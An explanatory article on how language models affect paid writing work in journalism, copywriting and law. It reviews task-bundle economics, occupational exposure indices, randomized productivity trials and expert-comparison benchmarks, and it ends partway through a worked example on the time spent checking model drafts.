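# Automation of professional writing by language models: journalism, scriptwriting and legal drafting

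## What does it mean to automate writing work?

Automating professional writing means having a language model do some of the writing that people do for a living. Language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write, edit and summarise in response to instructions. They now draft news stories, marketing copy, scripts, contracts and court briefs. How much paid work they have taken from people is a separate question, and discussions of it often don't distinguish between what a model can do, what employers and clients have done with it, and what people expect to happen. For example, a model may write a passable press release without any company having let its press officer go.

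### Who writes for a living

Reporters write the news, and editors plan, review and revise what others write. Copywriters write advertisements and product pages, screenwriters write for film and television, and technical writers produce manuals and how-to guides. Lawyers draft contracts, wills and lawsuits. Paralegals assist them by organising files, researching the law and drafting documents.

Most of these people work in law, and few of them would call themselves writers. The United States had about 864,800 lawyers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*, a profile in the US government's handbook of occupations. The bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* adds another 376,200 people. Its *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* counts 49,300 jobs, and its *Technical Writers* counts 46,400 for 2025. Lawyers also earn much more. In May 2025 the median reporter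 earned $62,200 a year and the median writer or author, a category that includes copywriters and screenwriters, earned $76,910, according to the bureau's figures for media occupations. The median lawyer earned $159,670.

Professional writing involves much the same steps whatever the product. Someone finds material, decides what is worth using, drafts, revises, checks the draft and takes responsibility for the result. For example, a reporter hears that a company has settled a lawsuit, decides that the settlement is news, writes six hundred words, cuts them to four hundred, calls the company to confirm the sum, and responds when the company's lawyer complains.

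Drafting is only part of a reporter's or lawyer's job. Writing stories is one of eight typical duties the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for reporters, along with others such as cultivating sources, interviewing people and reviewing copy for accuracy. Preparing and filing documents is one of six duties it lists for lawyers. O*NET, the US database that breaks occupations into tasks, rates the importance of "getting information" at 96 out of 100 in its entry *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, and rates photographing or filming events (79) above writing blog entries about the news (75). These lists and ratings do not measure hours, so a reporter may still spend half the week writing.

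Models are much more useful for some of these steps than for others. They can search the web, read thousands of pages of filings and summarise a transcript, but they can only gather material that somebody has already written down or recorded, and they have no long acquaintance with a source who talks only to people he trusts. They can rank leads and point out where two statements conflict, and they do this better when they have more background. They are strongest at drafting, and can turn notes into a complete text in whatever form the user wants in seconds or minutes. They can also cut a draft to length or change its tone as often as anyone asks. They can check a draft line by line against a source document, but they sometimes produce hallucinations, meaning false statements or invented sources, so a person still has to review their checks. Nobody can hold a model responsible for the result,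 since clients cannot sue it and editors cannot fire it.

### Tasks and bundles

Economists who study automation treat an occupation, such as reporting, as a bundle of tasks, such as interviewing, drafting and checking. A machine usually takes over some of these tasks and leaves the rest. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), sets out the standard model. For each task, a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and picks the cheaper. But it cannot substitute one task for another, because the product needs all of them. The review gives the example of a car, where welding the chassis does not make up for missing brakes. Similarly, fluent drafting does not make up for a missing interview.

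Economists call AI a substitute when it does a task in place of a person, and a complement when it helps a person do the task faster or better. The same tool can be either. A copywriter who asks a model for ten headlines and reworks the best one is using it as a complement, while a shop owner who gets headlines from the model instead of hiring a copywriter is using it as a substitute. Substitution can lead to displacement, meaning a fall in paid work or employment, but it does not always, since a writer who loses one task may fill the time with others.

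How automation affects pay depends on which tasks are automated. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that if AI takes over the tasks that need little expertise, the remaining job demands more of it, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise. If AI supplies the expertise, more people can do the job and pay can fall. For example, AI that transcribes interviews removes a part of a reporter's job that anyone could do, while AI that lets a marketing assistant write competent copy gives copywriters a new competitor.

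A list of tasks doesn't show how hard it is to separate one task from the rest of a job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this difficulty with a job made up of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone while a human does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak. AI takes over one task, the job narrows, and workers lose out if demand for the product rises too little when its price falls. If the tasks can't be assigned independently to different workers, the bundle is strong. AI then improves the work, and the worker keeps the job and is better able to keep a share of the revenue.

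Garicano also explains the idea for general readers in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. The essay gives three reasons a bundle of tasks stays together: demand is unpredictable, doing some tasks makes a person better at others, and it is hard to tell who contributed what to a result.

A product description requires little work beyond the writing itself. The client knows in advance that it wants, say, eighty words on a kettle, and can put everything the writer needs into one message. Writing one description does little to prepare anyone for the next. The client can judge the text in half a minute, and if a detail is wrong, the shop corrects the page. So the client can buy the description on its own, from a person or from a model.

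A client who buys a court brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a judge, needs more than the text. The lawyer cannot know beforehand which points the other side will press, and relies on the research behind the brief to answer the judge's questions at the hearing. If the brief cites a case that does not exist, the court and the client will want to hold a person responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. Practising law also requires a licence, usually after law school and a bar exam. Even if a model writes most of the brief, the firm must still pay someone who knows it well enough to defend it.

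Some evidence from the freelance market is consistent with this. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients try to hire for on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled conversations and about 1.3% of the job posts. From early 2023 to early 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall, and the team suggests that clients now draft blog posts and product descriptions themselves. Over the year to the first half of 2026, the share of all posts for corporate and contract law rose by about half a percentage point, while the share for content writing fell by slightly more. The two datasets do not follow the same people, so they cannot show that any particular client replaced a freelancer with a chatbot.

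A strong bundle protects less than it may seem to. In Garicano's example of travel agents, those who survived online booking moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But employment is more than 60% below its peak. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a bundle can preserve the top job and still eliminate the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. In a law firm, automation might eliminate the job of the junior who used to draft the brief but not that of the partner who signs it.

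AI can also lead firms to split up the tasks bundled in a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that sets the boundaries of jobs by weighing the skill a broad job demands against the coordination that narrow jobs require. Firms keep tasks together partly because a hand-off leaves an expensive worker waiting. If AI takes over one of the tasks and the worker only has to verify it, that worker's time becomes cheaper and there is less reason to keep the tasks together. But AI that shortens tasks favors broader jobs, so the theory does not determine which jobs will be split up.

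Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI completes a task alone instead of assisting with it. The threshold is higher for messier work. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* covers the same ideas and lists a junior lawyer's routine contract clause among the clean, verifiable tasks where AI is already crossing the threshold. It half-jokingly adds writers' work to the list, which seems about right for someone who sells blog posts by the piece but premature for a reporter who spends most of the week getting people to talk.

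### What a cheaper article does to hours

If AI makes a piece of writing cheaper, the effect on writers' hours depends on how much more writing people buy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

In a market that buys 100 articles a month, each taking a writer ten hours, writers work 1,000 hours a month. Suppose AI cuts the labour in an article by 30%, to seven hours, and the price falls by the same percentage. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant, the number of articles sold grows by a factor of 0.7^(−e). Each article takes 0.7 times as long as before, so total hours change by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e).

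| Elasticity *e* | Articles sold | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 120 | about 837 | −16% |
| 1 | about 143 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | about 171 | about 1,195 | +20% |

The same technology therefore reduces work in one market and increases it in another. Hourly pay stays the same in both, because the price of each piece falls in proportion to the labour it takes, so writers' total income rises and falls with their total hours.

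Writers can easily fare worse than this in real markets. If an agency keeps the saving instead of lowering its price, clients order the same 100 articles and hours fall by the full 30%. If a model writes the whole article with no human time, selling more articles adds no hours. Demand may also be limited, since a shop needs only one description per kettle at almost any price. Demand for legal work could respond more to price, if lower fees brought in people who now go without a lawyer.

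Chin and colleagues offer a hint that demand for work may grow as AI makes it cheaper. Hourly Upwork contracts that involve AI ran to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days than other contracts in the same category and month. They liken this to the rebound effect in energy economics, where people use more energy when using it becomes cheaper. The finding is weak evidence about articles, though, because many of the AI projects build chatbots or produce video, and clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills.

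### Two routes to lost work

On this first route, the employer who buys the writing replaces the writer. A newspaper publishes match reports from a model, or an agency keeps three copywriters where it had five. Often a colleague using a chatbot takes over the writing. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, of the work messages to ChatGPT that match some occupation's tasks, 43.5% concern tasks from an occupation other than the user's own.

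The other route to automation is for readers to ask a chatbot instead of opening the article. The publication then loses advertising or subscriptions and lays off reporters, even though no model did their work. Falling traffic to news sites is the usual sign. Lawyers lose work in the same way when people have a chatbot draft their wills instead of calling one.

A strong bundle of tasks helps protect a writer's job from an employer's decision to automate, but not from readers' decisions to leave. Exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a model could do or speed up, don't capture this risk either, because they rate the writer's tasks and not the publication's audience. Elastic demand also offers less protection in this case, because when readers leave, demand falls at every price, and a cheaper article may not bring them back.

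When readers turn to a language model instead of a professional's work, the effect on jobs is also harder to separate from older causes of job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of reporters to fall by 4% between 2024 and 2034. It attributes the decline to falling advertising revenue and the consolidation of news companies, and doesn't mention AI. For technical writers, it expects growth of 1% from 2025 to 2035 and says AI may slow hiring by making each writer more productive.

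### How researchers measure the effects

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, then compare how fast and how well they work. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to AI. Trials are good at showing how AI affects a person's performance on a task, but they seldom run long enough to show whether employers then hire fewer people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which makes them a better guide to simple writing than to complex work such as drafting a legal brief.

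Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. Suppose that job posts for writers fell by 30% after the release of ChatGPT, while posts for work it could hardly affect fell by 10%. The method attributes the remaining 20 percentage points of the fall in writing posts to ChatGPT. This is valid only if posts for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT.

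Estimates of AI's effect on writers depend heavily on the comparison group. If publishing slumps in the same months that AI tools arrive, the method will count the slump as an effect of AI. A study can also understate the effect. If it compared reporters with advertising staff at the same newspapers, it would miss nearly all the job losses caused by AI drawing readers away, because both groups lose their jobs when readers leave.

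## Which writing occupations are most exposed?

Researchers running difference-in-differences studies often use an index of exposure scores to decide which occupations AI affects most. Most indices place writers and authors near the top, with reporters, editors and technical writers close behind and lawyers lower. The indices differ much more in how large these gaps are and in what a high score means for a person's job.

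### What a model could do

Several later indices build on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023; revised version in *Science*, 2024). The paper's raters judged whether a language model would let a person do each task and work activity that O*NET lists for an occupation in half the time or less without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

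A task gets the rating E1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time, E2 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would. Eloundou and colleagues then calculate three scores for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks rated E1. Zeta is the share rated either E1 or E2. Their main score, beta, lies between the two:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Suppose a reporter's job consisted of five tasks.

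| Task | Rating | Counts towards β | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story from notes | E1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cut the story to length | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Search old council minutes | E2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Check quotes against recordings | E2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Meet and interview sources | E0 | 0 | 24 |

The points add up to 3 out of 5, so beta is 60%. Alpha is 40% and zeta is 80%. But this reporter spends most of the week with sources. If tasks were weighted by hours, beta would be 12 out of 40, or 30%. Eloundou and colleagues gave every task equal weight when they ranked the most exposed occupations, so their list can overstate the exposure of people who spend most of their time on one task a model can't do.

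The human raters in "GPTs are GPTs" gave writers and authors a beta of 82.5%, second only to survey researchers, and a zeta of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4, which rated tasks using similar instructions, gave proofreaders a beta of 95.5% and reporters a zeta of 100%. The reporters' score is less meaningful than it seems because GPT-4 gave a perfect zeta to 86 occupations, while human raters gave one to only 15. A perfect zeta also implies that software could halve the time reporters spend on every task, including interviews.

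Some of the human ratings are also hard to believe. The raters judged that a chatbot alone could halve the time needed for 68.8% of the tasks of poets, lyricists and creative writers, the O*NET category closest to screenwriting. They were judging the chatbots of early 2023, and many had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI but had not necessarily written scripts. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the raters did not come from a diverse range of occupations. Other ratings may now be too low, since chatbots can search the web and read long documents, which in 2023 might have required the extra software that E2 assumes.

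The paper also relates exposure to the skills O*NET lists as important for each job. With other skills held equal, occupations that rely most on writing have a beta about 47 percentage points higher than those that rely on it least. Relying on critical thinking lowers beta by about 20 points. This fits newsrooms and law firms, where drafting is much more exposed than deciding what to write.

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, and a Polish research institute published an index that sorts occupations by how far AI could automate their tasks. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, reports that it draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. Its evidence includes surveys of workers, which partly answers the complaint that the raters knew AI but not the jobs. The index divides exposed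 occupations into four levels. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in exposed jobs and 3.3% are in the top level, and describes clerical and digital roles as the most exposed. In its news release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says jobs are more likely to be transformed than replaced.

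### What people use models for

Ratings of what a model could do say nothing about whether anyone uses it that way. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They had a language model match each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as editing documents or responding to customer inquiries, and recorded separately what the user wanted and what the chatbot did. The score for an occupation is a sum over its activities:

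score = sum of (covered × completion × scope × importance)

*Covered* is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 if not. *Completion* is the share of conversations involving the activity in which Copilot finished the task. *Scope* is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. *Importance* is the weight of the activity in the occupation.

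In the study by Tomlinson and colleagues, writers and authors score 0.454, ahead of reporters (0.383), technical writers (0.373), proofreaders (0.369) and editors (0.367). For reporters, the covered activities make up about 82% of the job, completion averages 81% and scope averages 56%. Multiplying the three gives 0.37, close to the published score, which the researchers calculate activity by activity. Media and communication workers as a whole score 0.38, higher than any other group of occupations in the study. Lawyers, judges and related workers average 0.17, and legal support workers, who include paralegals, average 0.06.

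Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their scores depend on the 0.05% threshold they chose, so the scores are better for comparing occupations than for measuring any one of them. A reporter's score of 0.38, for example, doesn't mean that AI can do 38% of the job. But the differences between reporters, technical writers, proofreaders and editors are too small to support a ranking.

The study also has no information about who was using the chatbot. If a student asks Copilot to spellcheck a paper, the conversation counts as editing and raises the score for editors, so the score is a poor guide to how much editors use AI. It may still be relevant to their job prospects, because people who edit their own work with a chatbot are less likely to pay an editor.

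Press coverage can confuse the use of AI for an occupation's tasks with its use by people in that occupation. OpenAI's similar analysis of ChatGPT conversations shows that people use ChatGPT more for the kinds of tasks that belong to the most vulnerable jobs, but it doesn't include data on users' occupations. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) described the analysis as showing that workers in those jobs already use AI for three times as many of their tasks as workers in less exposed jobs.

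*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduces a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it enough at work, according to Claude's usage records. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that helps a person do it gets half. The measure then averages the tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

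The reporter with five tasks would score much lower on this measure than on beta. Suppose Claude's records show many people getting help with writing and cutting stories, but hardly anyone using it on council minutes or recordings. Writing and cutting take 8 hours, which count at half weight, so observed exposure is 4 hours out of 40, or 10%. The job's beta was 60%, with every task counted equally.

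Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's actual use covers 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. Massenkoff and McCrory don't discuss writers, but they mention representing clients in court as an example of legal work that AI still can't do.

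For every 10 points of additional exposure on their observed measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects job growth to 2034 that is 0.6 percentage points lower. The beta scores alone have no such link to the projections. The link is slight, and it is with forecast employment, not actual jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

### From exposure to job risk

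Two projects from 2026 try to estimate which exposed jobs are in danger. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, projects that AI will eliminate 57% of writers' and authors' jobs within two to five years. That is the largest share for any occupation, ahead of computer programmers at 55%.

To reach this figure, the group first uses data from Claude and Copilot to estimate how far AI already automates each task. It assumes automation follows an S-shaped curve over time and moves every task the same distance along it. It then works out how much work would be left in each job and how much expertise that work would require. Finally, it converts these changes into job losses with a formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to employment changes in recent decades, and reduces the estimate for physical jobs.

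The results depend heavily on the chosen distance along the curve. Across the whole economy, the middle scenario projects a loss of 9.3 million jobs, with a plausible range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. These figures leave out any jobs that AI creates. Digital Planet calls its results scenarios, not a forecast, which is a sensible way to read the 57%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of slight growth for technical writers, an occupation that Digital Planet lists among those where AI could do most both to help workers and to displace them.

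Digital Planet publishes a separate exposure score, which combines the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues with two older measures. Reporters score 91.7 out of 100, which ranks them 14th of 757 occupations. The score doesn't measure the share of reporters who will lose their jobs or the share of their work that AI can do. Writers and authors, who have the largest projected job loss, are not in the top 20.

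Richmond (2026) of OpenAI argues in *The AI jobs transition framework* that exposure alone is too blunt to show which jobs are at risk. The framework also considers whether a job still needs a person because the law requires a licensed professional, the service depends on a human relationship, or the work is physical. It also considers whether demand is elastic enough to make up for the labour that AI saves.

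Richmond sorts 921 occupations into four groups. Jobs at high automation risk, 18% of the total, are exposed to AI, have little need for a human worker and can't count on enough new demand. Jobs that will reorganise, 24%, are exposed but still need people, and may employ fewer of them as each worker gets more done. Another 12% could grow with AI, and the remaining 46% face less immediate change.

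In the MarketWatch article *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, Kollmeyer reports that editing is at high risk, technical writers and legal services will reorganise, and the creative arts could grow. The case for lawyers is the clearest, since much of their work requires a licence. Richmond points out that licensing doesn't guarantee as many jobs for lawyers, because each one may handle more cases without enough new clients to keep everyone busy.

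The evidence for the other placements is weaker. Richmond had versions of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge how much each occupation needs a person and estimate how much more of its output customers would buy if the price fell by 10%. Richmond describes the demand figures as rough proxies. It is unclear why technical writing should need a person more than editing does, since writing a manual requires no licence, physical work or personal care. Placing lawyers among jobs that will reorganise assumes that cheaper legal services would not attract enough new clients, and there is little direct evidence either way.

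Richmond estimates that ChatGPT use covers 23.8% of working time in the high-risk group and 22.7% in the group that could grow. The distinction between an editor at risk and a scriptwriter who might prosper therefore depends mostly on the model's estimates about people and prices, and hardly at all on how much people use AI for their tasks.

### Where the measures agree

The table gives the scores for writing and legal occupations. The Eloundou column has gaps because Eloundou and colleagues report scores only for the occupations that scored highest on each of their measures.

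| Occupation | Eloundou and colleagues (share of tasks) | Tomlinson and colleagues (0 to 1) | Digital Planet | OpenAI framework, as Kollmeyer reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | β 82.5%, ζ 100% (human raters) | 0.45 | 57% of jobs lost | Could grow (creative arts) |
| Reporters | ζ 100% (GPT-4) | 0.38 | Exposure score 91.7 | – |
| Editors | – | 0.37 | Highly vulnerable | High automation risk |
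| Proofreaders | β 95.5% (GPT-4) | 0.37 | – | – |
| Technical writers | – | 0.37 | Highly vulnerable | Will reorganise |
| Lawyers | – | 0.17 (with judges) | Next in line after the most vulnerable | Will reorganise |
| Paralegals | – | 0.06 (legal support workers) | – | Will reorganise (legal services) |

The columns measure different things, so 57% in one cannot be compared with 82.5% in another. The order of the occupations is more informative, and its broad pattern seems solid. Writers and authors are at or near the top of every column that has a figure for them. People who write for the media score far higher than lawyers in the Copilot data, and Digital Planet also places legal professionals behind writers and editors.

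It is less clear which legal occupations are most exposed. Legal support workers score well below lawyers in the Copilot data, although a paralegal's document work looks at least as easy to automate as a lawyer's advice. By contrast, a related job, legal secretaries and administrative assistants, got a zeta of 100% in GPT-4's ratings for Eloundou and colleagues. The low Copilot score may mean only that few people ask a free chatbot to organise case files.

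The category "writers and authors" also includes both people who write short product descriptions and people who write television series, and a single score can't describe both. Richmond's optimism about the creative arts and Digital Planet's 57% may therefore apply, at least in part, to different people.

Exposure indices vary in how closely they agree. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two earlier indices, one based on patents and the other on how AI performs on standard tests. Correlations among newer indices are higher. Schaal's own scores correlate with those of Eloundou and colleagues at 0.72, and the Copilot scores correlate with them at 0.73. The second correlation is more convincing because it compares predictions with use, while both sets of ratings in the first come at least partly from language models reading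 the same O*NET tasks. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, compared several studies and found that they disagree more about occupations with higher average exposure, so estimates for writers are likely to vary more than estimates for janitors.

### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between possible and actual use. For example, Richmond notes that legal occupations have relatively high exposure scores, while legal work hardly appears in the Copilot conversations. Lawyers may have been slow to adopt AI, they may have been using it somewhere else, or the tasks may have been harder than the raters thought. The scores don't show which of these explanations is right.

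Exposure estimates also depend on which traffic a study covers. Copilot's conversations come from a free public chatbot, and Richmond uses ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts, so neither includes the specialised research tools that law firms buy. Massenkoff and McCrory also count traffic through Claude's programming interface, which lets other software send text to the model directly. A retailer that wanted ten thousand product descriptions would probably use this interface. An index based on chat alone would count a shopkeeper who asked for a slogan but miss the retailer, so it probably understates the kind of use most likely to replace a copywriter.

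The task lists also leave out working relationships. O*NET can list interviewing as a task, but it has no good way to record that a source talks to one particular reporter because they have known each other for ten years, or that a client trusts a lawyer with a family secret. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scores omit the value of what connects tasks. The human raters for Eloundou and colleagues often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. Gathering information from a database and from a frightened whistleblower may look much the same on such a list, so the scores for reporters are probably too high.

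Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the technology. *GPTs are GPTs* lists OpenAI as an affiliation for three of its four authors, Richmond works at OpenAI, everyone who wrote the Copilot study worked at Microsoft, and Massenkoff and McCrory work at Anthropic. These companies have reason to show that language models are useful for a lot of work and that few people will lose their jobs. Their numbers may still be right, and they have usage records that nobody else has. Digital Planet is based at a university and funded by foundations, but it depends on ratings from OpenAI and data from Anthropic and Microsoft, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The ILO's index is the most independent of the six. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has started to use the Copilot scores in its AI exposure categories, which will make those scores more influential.

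The choice of exposure index matters a great deal in research on lawyers' jobs but hardly at all for copywriters, whom almost any index would count as highly exposed. A study that sorted occupations by what a model could do would probably put lawyers in the affected group, while one that used the Copilot scores might put them in the comparison group. The two studies could reach opposite conclusions from the same employment records.

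## Do language models make writers faster, and is the writing better?

An exposure rating is a judgement that a model could halve the time a task takes, and randomized trials can test it. On short pieces where the writer already has all the facts, people using a model finish sooner and get better grades. There is less evidence on longer work, and checking the model's writing can use up much of the time saved.

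### The first trials

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran the best-known trial. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and consultants. Each did two short tasks from their own occupation, such as writing a press release, brief report or delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work.

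The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. The gap between weaker and stronger writers also narrowed. People who had done badly on the first task wrote better with ChatGPT, while those who had done well kept their high grades and mostly saved time.

The gap between good and poor writers may also narrow because people who paste in ChatGPT's answer get similar grades, however well they write themselves. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and suggest that it may explain some of the gains that inexperienced people make on simple tasks. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants did little editing. Whether weak writers improve or just paste matters for their pay, because a copywriter who has learned to write better is worth more to a client than one who pastes in text the client could get from ChatGPT directly.

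Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested more demanding work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing products and writing marketing copy, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got much higher grades. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes with details that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants working alone got it right, against 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. Graders thought the GPT-4 users' recommendations, even the wrong ones, were better written.

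A reporter with a leaked spreadsheet and six interviews is doing something close to that last task. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and a current one might well catch the detail in the interviews. But the consultants' mistake was to trust a fluent answer when they couldn't easily tell that the problem was beyond the model, and better models make that situation rarer without eliminating it.

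### What later trials add

Productivity gains tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed research up to September 2025 and put the gains at about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people use AI in their ordinary jobs. Gains were generally lower still in studies of organisations that adopted AI of their own accord. The review covers programming and customer support as well as writing, so the ranges are only a rough guide to what a newsroom or an agency could expect.

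In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI and half forbade it. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average essay to about the 63rd percentile.

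The students with AI spent about as long on the work as the others, but slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. In their chat logs, 56% asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. Professionals on a deadline may use it quite differently, since a copywriter, for example, is paid to produce text rather than to learn about its subject.

### Models against experts

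Most trials compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's work directly with a professional's. It is a benchmark, or standard test, that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, editors and reporters but not copywriters, screenwriters or technical writers.

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product, such as a legal brief. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each. On the published tasks, another expert from the same occupation sees the human's work and the model's without labels and ranks them. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons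 in which the expert judges the model's work at least as good as the human's.

The comparison is only partly blind, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name. Judgments of quality also varied, and two experts grading the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. The standard is demanding, because most clients don't hire writers with 14 years' experience for work such as press releases.

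These figures cover all 44 occupations together, and the separate evidence for editors, reporters and lawyers is older and weaker. Scores in the 2025 results varied widely between occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude matched or beat the experts on tasks that make up much of an editor's job. Models did less well in many occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client wants. That sounds more like reporting and law than editing, though Transformer names neither. Each occupation has only five published tasks, so a model that goes from losing to winning on one task gains 20 points, which makes even the result for editors uncertain.

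Win rates also varied widely with the format of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that models did worst when the product was plain text. Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain text and 46% on PDFs, and GPT-5's was 22% on plain text. The Decoder suggests that graders favour neat layout even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that format may not be the cause, because plain-text tasks also differ in occupation and type. Either way, overall scores from 2025 probably overstate how well the models write. GPT-5.5 may have closed the gap on plain text, but its overall score of 84.9% does not show whether it did.

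Newer models are harder to compare with people. EconoTimes (2026) noted that the test scores OpenAI released for its later model GPT-6 Astra did not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs the same tasks independently, put Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly first in late 2026, but it ranks models against each other, not against human experts.

### Work that the tests leave out

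In all these studies, the researchers supply most of the material. Noy and Zhang's participants did not have to find a source for the press release, and the professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks attached the files needed. Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark does not cover tasks that depend on communication between people, unwritten know-how or personal data. That excludes most of a reporter's week. The reporter in the earlier example spent 8 of 40 hours writing and cutting stories. If a model saved 40% of that time, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, it would save 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week.

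A GDPval request also spells out what the client wants, which editors rarely do. An editor who asks for "600 words on the council by four" expects the writer to know how the newspaper handles headlines, which councillor is suing it, and that it never calls a budget "historic". Patwardhan and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it often failed to work out the missing context. Giving the model a written house style should help with spelling and headlines, but it is harder to write down which stories readers are tired of.

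Graders in these trials also look at one piece at a time, so they cannot notice when many pieces sound alike. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that across several fields AI improves individual creative work but reduces the variety of the work as a whole. That loss of variety could hurt writers even if each piece is graded well. A travel site gains little from its fortieth polished guide to Lisbon if all forty recommend the same tram.

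Contractor and Reyes used software to measure how close in meaning students' essays on the same question were, and found that essays from the AI group were no more alike than the others. However, most of the AI group did not ask ChatGPT to draft anything, and both groups worked from the same short reading. The result is reassuring about people who use a model to understand a subject, but it is weaker evidence about an agency that produces all its copy with one model and one set of instructions.

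### What checking costs

Suppose a writer takes 60 minutes to draft an article from her own notes. With a model she has a draft in 20 minutes, then spends 30 minutes checking its names, figures and quotations against the notes, so she saves 10 minutes, or one-sixth of her time. But if she finds after checking that one draft in four is so bad that she has to start again, she will take longer on average with the model than without it.

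| Way of working | Drafting | Extra checking | Rewriting, on average | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Model, unchecked | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model, checked | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
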